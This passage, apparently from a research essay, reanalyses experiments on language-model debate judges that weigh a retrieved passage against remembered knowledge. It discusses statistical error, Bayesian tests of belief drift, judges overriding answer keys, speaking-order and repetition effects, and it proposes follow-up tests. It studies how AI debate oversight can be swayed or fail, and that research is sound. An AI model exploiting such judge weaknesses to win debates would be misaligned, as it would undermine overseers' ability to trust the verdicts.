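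Sonnet's flat d′ is also imprecise, because it is based on four rejected right passages after three rounds and two after five. Each value has a margin of error of about half a unit. The formula also assumes that the evidence for right passages varies as much as the evidence for wrong ones. Cacioli found unequal variances in all 42 conditions of an experiment with three small models, though that experiment concerned their confidence in their own answers. Correcting for a similar difference in variance here would turn Sonnet's flat result into a slight improvement, but the two results differ by less than one question.

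A shift in the criterion with little change in d′ would at least be typical of language models. *Represented but misread* (2026) tested changes meant to bias models' judgments, such as stating different base rates. In 14 comparisons where the scores had room to change, the criterion shifted reliably in all 14 and d′ in only three. Changing the order of the answer options also affected mainly the criterion. Unlike these changes, debate rounds can add real evidence as well as pressure, so they would not necessarily have the same effect.

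### Sampling error

Each accuracy figure comes from 300 questions, and another 300 of the same kind would give a somewhat different score. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the standard error of an accuracy p on n independent questions as

√(p(1 − p) / n).

At 50% accuracy and 300 questions, the standard error is 2.9 percentage points, which gives a 95% margin of about plus or minus 5.7 points. The margin is wider for a change between two conditions if the two sets of scores are treated as unrelated. Between one and five rounds, accuracy on false passages fell by 25.7 points (plus or minus 7.5) for Sonnet and by 5.3 points (plus or minus 6.8) for Haiku. Because Haiku's margin is larger than its drop, Haiku's judge may not have become any worse at rejecting false passages.

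Treating the scores as unrelated is too cautious, though, because the same questions appear at every debate length. Miller recommends comparing scores question by question, which removes the variation caused by differences in question difficulty. If Haiku's results at one and five rounds were correlated at 0.5, the margin would shrink to about 4.8 points, slightly less than Haiku's loss. The published totals don't show the correlation. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) reports that controlled experiments can detect differences several times smaller by pairing questions and averaging over repeated answers, but Zhou and colleagues appear to have run each debate once.

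The 60 questions at each offset are too few for the usual 95% confidence interval formula when a score is close to zero. For Sonnet's 2 correct verdicts out of 60 at offset 20, the formula gives a range of −1% to 8%. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) argues against such intervals for small tests and recommends methods designed for them. One of these, Wilson's interval, gives 1% to 11%.

Running the models at temperature zero doesn't remove this uncertainty. Miller warns that it can move randomness from repeated answers into differences between questions, or bias the score. At temperature zero, a judge that gives one answer a 51% probability picks it every time, just as a judge that gives it 99% does. A slight change in the first judge's probabilities can then flip many verdicts at once.

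### How many passages must be wrong for one round to win

Half the passages in the test were wrong, but a real system might retrieve a much smaller or larger share of wrong ones. Overall accuracy is again an average of the judge's accuracy on right and wrong passages, weighted by the share that are wrong, w. If going from one round to five raises accuracy by G on right passages and lowers it by L on wrong ones, one round is more accurate overall whenever w exceeds G / (G + L).

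| Model | Gain on right passages (G) | Loss on wrong passages (L) | One round wins above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 37.7 points | 25.7 ± 7.5 points | 59% wrong |
| GPT-4o | 26.0 | 12.0 ± 7.9 | 68% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 36.7 | 10.0 ± 7.3 | 79% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 53.7 | 7.0 ± 6.4 | 88% |
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 41.3 | 5.3 ± 6.8 | 89% |

These thresholds are high. If more than 59% of a system's passages were wrong, that would be a more serious problem than the length of its debates. Short debates protect against false passages but also discard correct ones, so on accuracy alone they are rarely the better choice. Haiku's threshold is also very uncertain, and if its true loss is zero, one round is never more accurate than a longer debate.

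Sonnet's threshold also depends on the kind of error in the passages. It would drop to about 46% if every false passage contained a subtle error (offset 20) and rise to about 79% if they all contained the most blatant errors (offset 200). If accepting a false passage did five times as much harm as rejecting a true one, one round would be the better choice for Sonnet once 23% of passages were wrong. That ratio of harms is plausible for a medical system that looks up drug doses.

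Llama did better with five rounds of debate than by reading the passages alone once about a quarter of the passages were wrong. GPT-4o did better with debate only once about 52% were wrong. Sonnet did better reading alone unless almost every passage was right.

### Whether the drift breaks the rules of probability

It is tempting to call the drift irrational on its face. If five rounds predictably bring a judge round to the passage, a sensible judge should apparently have believed the passage after one. Bayesian probability theory has a rule of this sort. Let p be the judge's present belief that the passage is right. Its expected future belief must equal p:

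E[future belief | present belief = p] = p.

New arguments may raise or lower the judge's belief, but the judge can't expect them to raise it on average. If it expected two more rounds to raise its belief in the passage from 40% to 60% on average, it would already have grounds for a belief of 60%. Mathematicians call this the martingale property, and it also underlies a theorem about consensus debate.

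The rule applies to beliefs, but Zhou and colleagues recorded verdicts, which show only which side of a threshold a belief fell on. In an example from Kamenica and Gentzkow's *Bayesian Persuasion* (2011), a judge believes that a defendant is guilty with probability 30% and convicts only if the probability reaches 50%. The prosecutor chooses an investigation that always incriminates the guilty and also incriminates three in seven of the innocent, and the judge knows these rates. An incriminating result comes up 60% of the time and raises the judge's belief to exactly 50%, so the judge convicts. Otherwise the belief falls to zero. The average belief is still 0.6 × 50% = 30%, but the conviction rate has risen from zero to 60%.

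Even innocent defendants fare worse under this perfectly rational judge. The judge's average belief in their guilt falls from 30% to about 21%, as it should, yet three in seven of them are convicted. A judge that accepts more false passages is therefore not necessarily reasoning badly either.

Sonnet's verdicts are consistent with a judge of this kind. Among the conflicts in which one answer was right, the passage was right in about 157 and wrong in about 143, so it was right 52% of the time. After one round, Sonnet accepted about 42 of the right passages and, if b was really zero, none of the wrong ones. Of the 258 passages it rejected, 45% were right, and a judge that gave each of them a 45% chance of being right would reject them all. After five rounds, Sonnet accepted about 155 right passages and 69 wrong ones, so 69% of the accepted passages were right, compared with only 3% of the rejected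 ones. A judge with well-calibrated beliefs could give both sets of verdicts while the average probability it assigned to the passage being right stayed at 52%, even though the number of accepted passages rose from 42 to 224.

A fall in accuracy would be more suspicious than a drift. If a judge weighs later arguments correctly, they should on average improve its accuracy or at worst leave it unchanged, because the judge could ignore them. Sonnet's correct verdicts fell from 386 to 372 out of 600 between three and five rounds, but this drop is within the margin of error.

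An experimenter could test the rule itself by asking the judge after every round how probable it is that the passage is right, across a mix of right and wrong passages. Among all the debates in which the judge said 40% after round one, its average answer after round three should still be 40%. *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating* (Augenblick and Rabin, 2019) presents a more elaborate test based on the same principle. The test adds up the squared changes in a person's belief and compares the total with the fall in uncertainty, measured as p(1 − p), where p is the probability the person gives. For a Bayesian the two must be equal on average, so someone who keeps changing their mind without becoming surer will fail. Augenblick and Rabin note that other tests are better at catching a drift towards one particular answer, which is the problem suspected here.

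*Martingale Score* (He, Shirado and colleagues, 2025) applies a test of this family to language models, including debates between two copies of one model. A separate model scored the belief expressed at each step from 0 to 1. He and colleagues then fitted a line relating each change in belief to the belief before it. A positive slope means that beliefs tend to move further in the direction they already lean. In debates about forecasting questions, none of the 18 combinations of model and prompt had a slope distinguishable from zero. In debates about whether a conference should accept a paper, 11 of the 18 had a significant positive slope. The slope would miss a uniform drift, though, because if every belief rose by 0.1, the slope would be zero and only the average change would show the drift.

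Even a clear drift in a judge's stated probabilities would not prove that it had broken Bayes' rule. *The Empirical Content of Bayesianism* (Molavi, 2021) proves that when there are finitely many possibilities and a person rules none of them out, any pattern of changing beliefs is consistent with Bayes' rule under some set of expectations about the evidence. The rule that beliefs shouldn't drift on average also requires those expectations to be correct. A judge that always underestimated how persuasive the passage's defender would be could follow Bayes' rule exactly and still drift towards the passage across many debates.

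## Why a judge may side with prior knowledge after one round

The simplest explanation for the one-round verdicts is that the judge gives more weight to what it learned in training than to the passage. When the two conflict, it picks the debater whose answer matches its training. This would be a change of behaviour, since the same models mostly followed the passage when they read it without a debate. But judging is a different task from answering, and some models do put their own knowledge first when they grade answers.

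### Grading against a wrong answer key

In *Judging Against the Reference*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) gave thirteen language models a judging task that should need almost no knowledge. Each model sees a question, a reference answer (the answer key) and a candidate answer, and decides whether the candidate agrees with the reference. They then replaced the reference with a wrong answer. For example, one question asks who won the award for best goalkeeper at the 2006 World Cup, and the original reference is Gianluigi Buffon. A "plausible swap" changed it to Jens Lehmann. A "random swap" changed it to Joyce John II, who is not a footballer and whose name came from another question in the dataset.

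Each question also had two candidate answers, one that agreed with the original reference and one that agreed with the swapped one. Two references and two candidates make four pairings. When the reference is Buffon, the judge should pass "Buffon" and fail "Lehmann". When the reference is Lehmann, it should pass "Lehmann" and fail "Buffon". Accuracy under each reference is the average over its two pairings, and the measure of interest is the accuracy gap:

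gap = accuracy with the original reference − accuracy with the swapped reference.

A judge that only compares the candidate with the reference has a gap of about zero. On SciQ, a set of science questions, random swaps cut GPT-4o's accuracy from 98.5% to 49.8%, a gap of 48.7 points. GPT-5's accuracy fell only from 97.6% to 95.3%.

GPT-4o marked nearly every answer it saw as incorrect, and its score of 49.8% is almost exactly what it would have got by marking them all incorrect. The table splits the SciQ scores under random swaps into the two pairings that use the swapped reference. A perfect judge would score 100% in every column.

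| Judge | Passed the answer that matched the swapped reference | Failed the original, true answer | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 14.0% | 85.5% | 49.8% |
| GPT-4.1 | 32.1% | 81.2% | 56.7% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 30.3% | 42.1% | 36.2% |
| Qwen3-4B (reasoning version) | 92.7% | 24.0% | 58.3% |
| GPT-5 | 98.8% | 91.8% | 95.3% |

Only Llama behaved much like a judge that relies on its own knowledge over the reference. It rejected most of the answers that matched the false reference and accepted 58% of the true answers that contradicted it. GPT-4o rejected both kinds, as if it accepted an answer only when both the reference and its own knowledge supported it. The small Qwen model tended to accept an answer if either source supported it.

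Two of these judges, Llama 3.3 70B and the same August 2024 version of GPT-4o, also took part in Zhou and colleagues' debates. A debate judge has to pick one of two answers, so GPT-4o couldn't have rejected both. Its grading shows that it tends not to approve statements that contradict its prior knowledge. In a debate, this would favour the answer that matches that knowledge, but the grading doesn't show a positive preference for that answer.

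### When the judge's knowledge mattered most

Several results from Lee and colleagues fit the idea that stronger knowledge makes a judge less willing to follow a reference. When they replaced people's names with either very famous or very obscure ones, the gap was larger with the famous names for every judge. A model can be confident that Dwayne Johnson did not play the Elephant Man, but it may have no prior belief about an obscure person. The gap was also larger for facts that never change than for facts that change quickly, which a model has less reason to be confident about.

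Larger models did not reliably have smaller gaps. With random swaps on general-knowledge questions, the gap was 23.7 points for Qwen2.5 with 7 billion parameters, 30.4 with 32 billion and 24.2 with 72 billion. Training a model to reason before it answers helped more, though unevenly. The reasoning version of Qwen3-30B had a SciQ gap of 13.8 points, compared with 49.3 for the ordinary version. For Qwen3-4B, the gap fell only from 44.3 to 40.0.

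Asking GPT-4o, an ordinary model, to write out its reasoning before grading had a different effect. Its SciQ gap fell from 22.0 to 17.8 points for plausible swaps but rose from 48.7 to 66.2 for random ones. Lee and colleagues read 50 cases in which reasoning had turned a right grade into a wrong one, and in all 50 the model had explicitly overruled the reference. In one, the reference and the candidate both named Bing Russell as Mowgli's main enemy in *The Jungle Book*. GPT-4o wrote that the answer should be Shere Khan and marked the candidate wrong.

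A plain instruction to use only the reference reduced the gap for random swaps to 34.1 points. Worked examples of swapped references didn't help, and the gap with them was 49.2 points. The judges in the debate experiment gave their verdicts before any justification, so visible reasoning of this kind can't have caused their preference after one round.

In their most direct test, Lee and colleagues took questions the judge had answered wrongly and made its wrong answers the new references. The gap almost disappeared. They conclude that a judge can grade reliably as long as the reference agrees with what the judge believes.

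The other half of that comparison does not fit the memory explanation well. On these questions, the original reference is right and contradicts the judge's belief. A judge that put its memory first should have done badly with the original reference and well with its own answer, making the gap clearly negative. A gap near zero means the judges accepted a correction about as readily as a confirmation. Perhaps they held their mistaken beliefs only weakly. Some of the disagreements were also slight, such as "secularism" instead of "separationism" as the word for the separation of church and state.

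This is also the situation in which the one-round debate judges behaved most strangely. They were given a correct passage but usually chose the wrong answer they remembered. *Judging Against the Reference* offers a good explanation of why a judge might reject a false passage about something it knows well, but it doesn't reproduce the rejection of true passages about things the judge has got wrong.

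### GPT-5.2 and the opposite failure

Despite GPT-5's small gap, newer models may not have outgrown the problem. The results in *Task Matters* are less encouraging, though they come from a different task. The experiment first established which of two documented answers a model believed. The model then answered a multiple-choice question accompanied by a passage that supported that belief or contradicted it, either plausibly or implausibly.

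When instructed to use only the passage, GPT-5.2 was about 31 percentage points less accurate on passages that implausibly contradicted its prior knowledge than on passages that matched it. *Task Matters* calls this the largest drop of any model, but in the paper's full results Qwen2.5-14B drops further, from 87.4% to 41.6%.

GPT-5.2 had the largest loss when the instructions were reversed and it was told to ignore the passage and answer from its own beliefs. It scored 89.2% when the passage agreed with those beliefs, 33.7% when the passage contradicted them plausibly, and 71.8% when the contradiction was implausible. GPT-5.2 also relied on its memory when it was supposed to use the passage, but to a lesser extent. Its larger error, relying on the passage when told to ignore it, runs in the opposite direction from the one-round debate verdicts.

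These results don't contradict GPT-5's good score as a grader. A grader only has to compare a candidate with a reference, and the task's rules give the reference final authority, so a grader that prefers its own memory is disobeying them. In *Task Matters*, the model has to work out an answer for itself when a passage conflicts with its memory. A debate judge's task is closer to this, with the added difficulty that the judge, as far as Zhou and colleagues describe it, has no instruction about which source to favor. A debate judge that prefers its memory may therefore be using good judgment.

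*Task Matters* also includes a small test in which GPT-4o and two people graded 50 answers against a reference. Cohen's kappa measures agreement beyond chance and equals 1 when agreement is perfect. It was 0.90 between the two people but averaged 0.79 between GPT-4o and a person. One disputed answer said that toothache can be treated at home, which matched the reference, but it also recommended sandpaper and motor oil because the passage did. GPT-4o marked it wrong for being dangerous, which is understandable even though the instructions called for a pass.

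With only 50 answers, much of the difference between the two kappas could be due to chance. The paper's concern that stronger models may make more biased judges is based on GPT-5.2's performance when answering questions, but GPT-5.2 was not one of the graders.

### Doubt that the debate itself creates

The strongest evidence against the memory explanation is how well the same models did without a debate. When they read a correct passage on their own, all five answered about 99% of the questions correctly. After one round of debate, GPT-3.5 scored 36.7% with passages that were just as good. Its memory was the same in both conditions, so memory can't be the whole cause.

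GPT-3.5 also did not generally favor its memory over what it read. When given only false passages, it answered correctly just 9.0% of the time, although it could answer about 32% of those questions from memory. It therefore seems unlikely that the model would reject true passages in favor of its memory.

The debate itself may have made the judge doubt the passage, because one debater argues for a rival answer and attacks the passage's claim. After one round, the debater defending the passage has had little chance to respond, and if the opponent spoke last, no chance to answer the final attack. A cautious judge may treat even a weak unanswered objection as a reason to reject the claim, and a debater can say of any passage that it may contain an error or an outdated figure.

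Such an all-purpose objection would also explain why the size of the error hardly affected the one-round verdicts. Error size did affect the graders that Lee and colleagues tested, as one would expect from judges that check claims against what they know. GPT-4o's SciQ gap was more than twice as large for random swaps as for plausible ones.

The unreported speaking order is therefore important. Zhou and colleagues call the passage's defender Agent A and the memory's defender Agent B, and if the agents spoke in that order, the case for memory had the last word in every debate. (In the asymmetric debate that forms part of their own method, they do state the order, and there the passage's critic speaks first and its defender replies.)

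Speaking last can give a debater a large advantage. In *AI Debaters are More Persuasive*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) had four models debate 145 moral dilemmas and matters of opinion. The judge was Claude 3.5 Haiku, which was also one of the judges in the round-count experiment. In the turn-by-turn debates, the second speaker won far more often than chance would explain in five of the six pairings of models. The second speaker can respond to the argument just made, and nobody can refute its closing statement.

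Order effects can also favour the first speaker. *When Order Matters* (2026) reports this in debates where several models reach a majority answer without a separate judge. A strong model influenced the group more when it spoke before two weaker ones than after them.

The memory debater may have had another advantage. Carro and colleagues found that all four of their models won more often when they argued for positions they already held. In the round-count experiment, the memory debater always argued for the model's own answer, while its opponent had to argue against that answer whenever the two sources conflicted. The case for memory might have been more persuasive for that reason alone. The evidence is mixed, though, because when GPT-5 compared single arguments outside a debate, it rated those that went against the writer's beliefs as clearer and more relevant.

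The two explanations can also work together. A model may not use what it knows until something brings it up, as Pham Van and Tran found with Qwen3.5. When a debater states the remembered answer, the judge may recognize and accept it, even though the judge would not have produced that answer unprompted. In that case, the verdict would require both the judge's memory and the debater's claim.

### One model in every role

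The published results can't settle which explanation is right, because the same model played both debaters and the judge. Whenever a debater argued for a remembered answer, the judge presumably remembered that answer too. A simple model of the verdict makes the difficulty clear:

log-odds(judge picks the remembered answer) = α + βM + γD.

Here M is 1 if the judge remembers the answer and 0 if it doesn't, and D is 1 if a debater argues for the answer and 0 if none does. β is the effect of the judge's memory, γ is the effect of the debater's advocacy, and α covers everything else. In the round-count experiment, M and D were both 1 in every debate, so the verdicts give only the sum α + β + γ. Adding more questions, or more models that judge their own debates, would make the estimate of this sum more precise but would not separate its three terms.

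The scores without a debate may not be a reliable substitute for the missing case, where M is 1 and D is 0, because the two conditions also differed in the prompt and the form of the answer. Either difference could have affected the result.

Carro and colleagues' results are similarly ambiguous. Their judge tended to pick the same side of a question whichever models were debating, with 84.5% agreement across 24 judgments per question when the debaters wrote simultaneously. They infer that the judge's prior beliefs played a large part, but the agreement could also have arisen because one side of each question was easier to defend, whatever the judge believed beforehand.

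### Experiments that would separate the causes

The easiest test is to show the judge the question, the passage and the two answers without the arguments, and ask it to choose. If GPT-3.5 still scored near 37% on correct passages, the arguments would not be needed to explain its one-round verdicts. If it scored near 99%, the arguments would be the most likely cause. Fifty questions would be enough to distinguish such different scores.

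A low score could also mean that judges become suspicious of a passage whenever they see any rival answer next to it. The experimenter could check this by replacing the remembered answer with a wrong one that the judge doesn't believe. If the score were high, the experimenter could put the debate back piece by piece, starting with the opening statements, then the attack on the passage, and finally the reply. The point at which accuracy dropped would show which piece had created the doubt.

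A second experiment would use a judge whose prior answer differs from the debaters'. Suppose the passage about Lukhi correctly gives 2006, but the debaters' model has learned 1996. One judge has also learned 1996, while another has learned 2006 or no date. If only the first judge sides with 1996 after one round, its prior knowledge is probably responsible. If both do, the debate is more likely to be the cause. Models also differ in how easily arguments sway them, so it would be best to take two models, find questions on which each has learned something the other hasn't, and have both judge the same transcripts, so that each serves as a comparison for the other.

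*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* gives an experimental example of this. The experimenters put a true or a false general belief about a topic into the judge's instructions, asked which of two specific claims was right, and asked again after the judge had read a debate about them. The debaters didn't know what the judge believed. After reading the same set of debates, Claude Sonnet 4 chose the true claim 93.43% of the time with a true belief in its instructions and 8.08% of the time with a false one. With the false belief, its accuracy had been 13.13% before the debate.

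Since the debates were the same, the judge's starting belief must have produced the 85-point difference. This is the best evidence that a belief alone can decide a model's verdict, and it supports the memory explanation. The result may exaggerate the effect, because a model can treat a belief written into its instructions as a role, and a fact learned in training may influence its verdict less. The debates also had three turns per side and no passage. The size and even the direction of the change varied between models. Gemini 2.5 Pro, also given false beliefs, improved from 3.54% to 20.2%.

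Speaking order needs its own test, and the remedy is to run every debate twice, once with each side going first. The debaters would have to write new arguments each time, since replies make no sense in reverse order. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, used a regression that would suit the results. They asked 369 people to read AI debates about detective stories and name the culprit. They wanted to know whether rhetorical tricks, such as jargon or needless length, swayed people towards the side that used them, and found an average shift of 8.6 points. The same method works if the "trick" is having the last word:

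log-odds(judge picks the remembered answer) = α + βX,

where X is +1 when the memory debater speaks last and −1 when it speaks first. A large β would mean that much of the one-round preference came from the unanswered attack. If β were close to zero and α stayed high, the judge would be favouring the remembered answer whoever spoke last, and the experimenter would need the other two tests to find out why.

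## Why longer debates may favour the supplied passage

After one round, the judges rejected many correct passages. By the third round, they accepted nearly all of the correct passages and usually more of the false ones too. The cause must be something that changes during a debate. The judge's training stays the same, and the judge can read the whole passage from the start. Extra rounds add only more argument from the same two debaters.

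The extra argument in a longer debate could move the verdict in five ways. The passage's defender may keep finding evidence to quote while its opponent repeats what it remembers. Repetition and length may sway the judge by themselves. The advantage of speaking last may fade. The debater arguing from memory may concede. Or the judge may stop checking what the debaters claim. No published experiment appears to separate these causes in Zhou and colleagues' debates, so all five are conjecture there, though some have good support in other settings.

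### Quoted evidence against a remembered answer

In the Lukhi debate, the debater defending 1966 can quote the sentence that reports the census. In later rounds it can show that the passage describes the right village and ask for its opponent's source. The opponent can repeat that it recalls 2006, but it probably can't name a source, because a language model usually can't trace a fact back to the text it learned it from. If it makes up a reference, the other side has something new to attack.

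On this account, the defender's lead should grow while it still has details to quote, then level off once it has used them up. Most of the shift had happened by round three, which fits this prediction. But this judge already has the passage, unlike the judges in the experiments where debate beat consultancy. By quoting it, the defender can only draw attention to a sentence or explain why it matters, and a judge that had already weighed the passage properly would have little reason to change its verdict.

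The evidence for this cause is indirect. Carro and colleagues had GPT-5 compare single arguments, and it judged that models cited more evidence, gave more examples and attacked the opponent more when they argued against their own beliefs. A model defending the passage is in that position whenever the passage contradicts its beliefs. But the same models won fewer debates when they argued against their beliefs, so citing more evidence evidently isn't enough to win.

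People who judge debates seem to benefit from focusing on evidence. In Liu and colleagues' detective-story debates, 242 participants explained their verdicts. Those who focused on physical evidence named the culprit correctly 77% of the time, compared with 46% for the rest, who wrote about things like motive or opportunity. The debaters were told not to invent facts, so the evidence was sound. With a falsified passage, the same habit would lead a judge to the wrong answer.

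To test whether longer debates favour the supplied passage because its defender has something to quote, an experimenter could also give a document to the debater defending the remembered answer. This document would match the supplied passage in style and length but support the remembered answer, and the judge would see both. If quoting is the cause, the judge should no longer drift toward the supplied passage as the debate gets longer. An easier test would leave the documents unchanged and delete every quotation from the finished transcripts before the judge reads them. If the judge then catches as many false passages after five rounds as after one, the quotations were responsible for the drift.

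### Repetition and length

Each message could be up to 300 tokens long, so the argument after the initial answers grows from at most 600 tokens in one round to at most 3,000 in five. Debaters with little new to say will repeat themselves, and a judge may treat a claim it has read six times as better supported than one it has read twice.

Repetition doesn't obviously favour either answer, though, because both debaters get the same number of turns. If each names its own answer once at the start and once per round, then after *n* rounds the remembered answer has appeared *n* + 1 times and the passage's answer *n* + 2 times, since it also appears in the passage. The ratio is 3 to 2 after one round and 7 to 6 after five. A judge that relied only on this ratio would therefore favour the passage's answer less as the debate got longer.

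A longer debate could still favour the passage if a long prompt makes the judge rely less on what it learned in training. *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models* (2025) reports that GPT-5's stated beliefs shifted by 54.7% after ten rounds of discussion about moral dilemmas and safety, and that Grok 4's views on political issues shifted by 27.2% after it read texts from the opposing side. But Grok 4 read only one side, whereas a debate transcript argues for both answers, including the one the judge remembers. The ClashEval result is also evidence against this effect, since GPT-4o adopted false answers less often when it received four extra documents.

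Long arguments may make a judge less reliable. *Can LLMs Judge Debates?* (2025) compared models' rankings of the arguments in online debates with rankings calculated from a formal theory of argumentation. With plain instructions, the models did best on short arguments and poorly on long ones, and their performance also varied with an argument's place in the debate. Worked examples with step-by-step reasoning reduced both effects. The judges in the round-count experiment gave their verdicts before any reasoning and apparently had no examples, so they may have been prone to such errors. The errors would make their verdicts noisier, but that doesn't explain why they should favour the passage.

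Length could favour one side if that side wrote more than the other. In Liu and colleagues' experiment, making one side wordier moved people's verdicts towards it by 11.1 points, with a 95% interval from −0.8 to 22.3, so the true effect could be zero. The estimate probably overstates the effect of wordiness alone, because the wordier side also had an extra supporting reason and the experimenters kept only altered debates that had swayed at least one of six AI judges. Zhou and colleagues gave both debaters the same limit and don't report whether the passage's defender, who had more to quote, wrote longer messages.

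One test would be to pad one-round debates by having each debater restate its message in new words, with no new arguments, until the transcript was as long as a five-round one. If length or repetition causes the drift, the judge should treat the padded debates like five-round debates. The reverse test would be to condense five-round debates to the length of a single round while keeping every distinct argument.

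### Speaking order

Speaking order could explain the drift towards the passage only if the advantage of speaking last changes with the length of the debate, since the same debater speaks last at every length. That advantage may shrink in longer debates, because the last message is one of two in a one-round debate and one of ten in a five-round debate. If the memory's defender spoke last and the judge favoured the most recent argument, the passage would be at its greatest disadvantage after one round and would recover later. Speaking order would then explain both the early rejection and the later acceptance. If the passage's defender spoke last, the same reasoning would predict a drift away from the passage.

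Longer debates may also favour the passage because they give its defender a chance to reply. If the debater defending the remembered answer spoke second, and its unanswered attack made the judges distrust the passage, most of the shift towards the passage should come in round two, when the passage's defender can first reply. Running two-round debates, which the experiment left out, would be an easy way to test this.

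Experiments have given conflicting results on whether it helps to speak first or second. Carro and colleagues' judge favoured the second speaker. Liu and colleagues' human judges were right 63% of the time when the side naming the true culprit spoke first and 41% when it spoke second, so the first speaker won about 60% of the time whether it was right or wrong. But the study used only four stories, each with a fixed speaking order, so the first speakers may have had the more plausible suspects by chance.

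The strength of the effect varies among AI judges. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) reports that GPT-4o's verdicts on claims about Covid and the climate depended more on whether the correct debater spoke first than did those of Qwen2.5-7B, a much smaller model. Outside debate, Feng, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?*, gave three models 1,120 pairs of answers in both orders. Swapping the order made verdicts inconsistent on 25.3% of the pairs for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, 44.4% for Qwen3-4B and 76.2% for Llama 3 8B.

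*When Order Matters* measured the effect of speaking first in consensus debates. Two copies of a weaker model and one stronger model answered 798 multiple-choice questions. They spoke in turn for four rounds, each reading everything written so far, and the majority's final answer became the group's answer. The analysis used questions on which the two sides disagreed before the debate and the group chose one of their answers. Across ten combinations of models, the group chose the stronger model's answer in 79.84% of these cases when that model spoke first and in 58.83% when it spoke last. The groups' accuracy was 68.78% and 66.43% respectively.

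In those debates, only the first speaker answers before seeing anyone else's view, and the others can then adopt its answer. Debaters with assigned sides can't do this without abandoning their instructions. *When Order Matters* also cites an experiment by Zhang and colleagues (2026) that is closer to a judge's situation. It varied only the order of independently written viewpoints, and the later ones had more influence. Speaking early may thus shape what other participants write, while a reader gives more weight to what comes last.

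The two-order test for one-round verdicts would also show how much of the drift depends on order if experimenters ran it at every length. The regression then needs terms for the number of rounds:

log-odds(judge picks the passage's answer) = α + βX + γr + δXr,

where X is +1 when the passage's defender speaks last and −1 when it speaks first, and r is the number of rounds after the first. The drift averaged over both orders is γ. If a fading last-word advantage explains the whole drift, β should be positive, δ negative and γ close to zero. If γ is clearly positive, the judges move towards the passage whoever speaks last.

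### Concessions by the memory's defender

The debater that defends the remembered answer is a copy of a model that usually accepts the passage when it reads it outside a debate. Its instructions tell it to hold its position, but every round gives it another argument for the passage. It may begin to hedge, for example by writing that 2006 is only its recollection and that the passage could be right. A judge that sees one debater weaken its claim has good reason to favour the other, which leads to the correct verdict when the passage is right.

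If concessions cause the drift, the judge's verdict should change mainly in debates that contain one. Concessions should also be more common when the false answer is plausible or the model only weakly recalls the true one. Zhou and colleagues don't report how often their debaters conceded.

How readily a model gives way affects the outcome of consensus debates. In a second experiment, *When Order Matters* used personality prompts to make the stronger model more or less agreeable when it spoke last. Making it less agreeable raised its influence by 9.55 points and the group's accuracy by 1.64 points. Making it more agreeable lowered its influence by 11.07 points and the group's accuracy by 5.13 points. In a judged debate, a stubborn debater would help only when the answer it remembered was right.

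Tian, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Agent Debate with Memory Masking*, studied how errors build up in consensus debate. Here "memory" means the answers from the previous round, which each model reads before it answers again. In one example, a model that solved a mathematics problem correctly in the first round read another model's wrong solution and switched to a wrong answer in the second. Their mathematical analysis assumes that a model that reads N wrong answers will give a right one with probability

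e^(−αN),

where a smaller α means that wrong answers mislead the model less. With α at 0.5, the probability is 61% after one wrong answer, 37% after two and 22% after three.

This formula is assumed, not measured, and it would probably overstate the pressure on a debater in a judged debate. It counts wrong answers from separate participants, whereas five messages from one opponent repeat the same claim. The debater also rereads its own earlier arguments supporting the answer it remembered.

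Tian and colleagues' remedy is to remove suspect answers before the next round. In one version, the models label each earlier answer as right, wrong or uncertain. Another keeps only the answer with the lowest perplexity, meaning the one whose wording was most predictable to the model. The gains were mostly small and varied by model. Perplexity-based masking raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B by 9.0 points on a set of mathematics problems, but lowered that of QwQ-32B from 79.2% to 75.0% on the same set. Going from two rounds to as many as ten generally improved Qwen2.5-7B's performance but sometimes lowered DeepSeek-Math-7B's. The improvement in Qwen2.5-7B suggests that accumulated errors do not always outweigh corrections.

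Some evidence counts against concessions as the main cause of the drift in judged debates. The debater defending the memory argues for its own belief, and doing so made Carro and colleagues' debaters more persuasive. It also made them less aggressive, so the memory's defender might leave weak claims unchallenged without conceding.

Counting concessions in saved transcripts would be a useful start, but it couldn't show whether they cause judges to move towards the passage. A passage that persuades the debater may also persuade the judge, with or without a concession. Testing the cause would require an experiment, such as making the debater who defends the remembered answer rewrite any message that concedes a point. If judges still moved towards the passage, concessions would not be necessary for the effect. Adding a concession to a one-round debate would test whether a concession is enough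 to produce it.

### Whether the judge stops checking

A judge can check a debater's statements against the passage and its own knowledge, or it can treat them as testimony, in which case it may just summarise what each side said and decide which sounded better. As the transcript grows, summarising becomes easier than checking, and the debater defending the passage may sound better because it can quote from it.

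*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) provides the best evidence that judges can behave this way. In its debates, one model, the proposer, solved a programming problem or a visual logic puzzle. A second copy of that model, the critic, decided for itself whether the solution was right and argued for that view. A weaker model then judged whether the solution was right. The judge could see the whole problem and the solution, so no evidence was hidden from it. In the baseline, a form of consultancy, the proposer defended its solution without a critic.

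They scored the judges by macro-F1. The F1 score for right solutions is

F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN),

where TP is the number of right solutions the judge approved, FP the number of wrong ones it approved and FN the number of right ones it rejected. A matching score covers wrong solutions, and macro-F1 is the average of the two. If 70% of solutions were right and a judge approved everything, it would be 70% accurate but would have a macro-F1 of only 41%.

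Debate improved the scores in three of the five debater-judge pairings. The table gives the gain over consultancy in percentage points. It also gives the share of correct verdicts in which the judge did its own checking, broken down by what the judge had read besides the problem.

| Debaters / judge | Task | Gain from debate | Solution only | Solution and proposer's speeches | Solution and critic's opening | Full debate |
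|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 / Opus 4.5 | Logic | +15.7 | 98% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro / Gemini 3 Flash | Logic | +14.0 | 78% | 88% | 100% | 91% |
| Qwen3.5-122B / Qwen3.5-35B | Code | +14.0 | 94% | 99% | 97% | 98% |
| gpt-oss-120B / gpt-oss-20B | Code | +1.4 | 67% | 82% | 16% | 31% |
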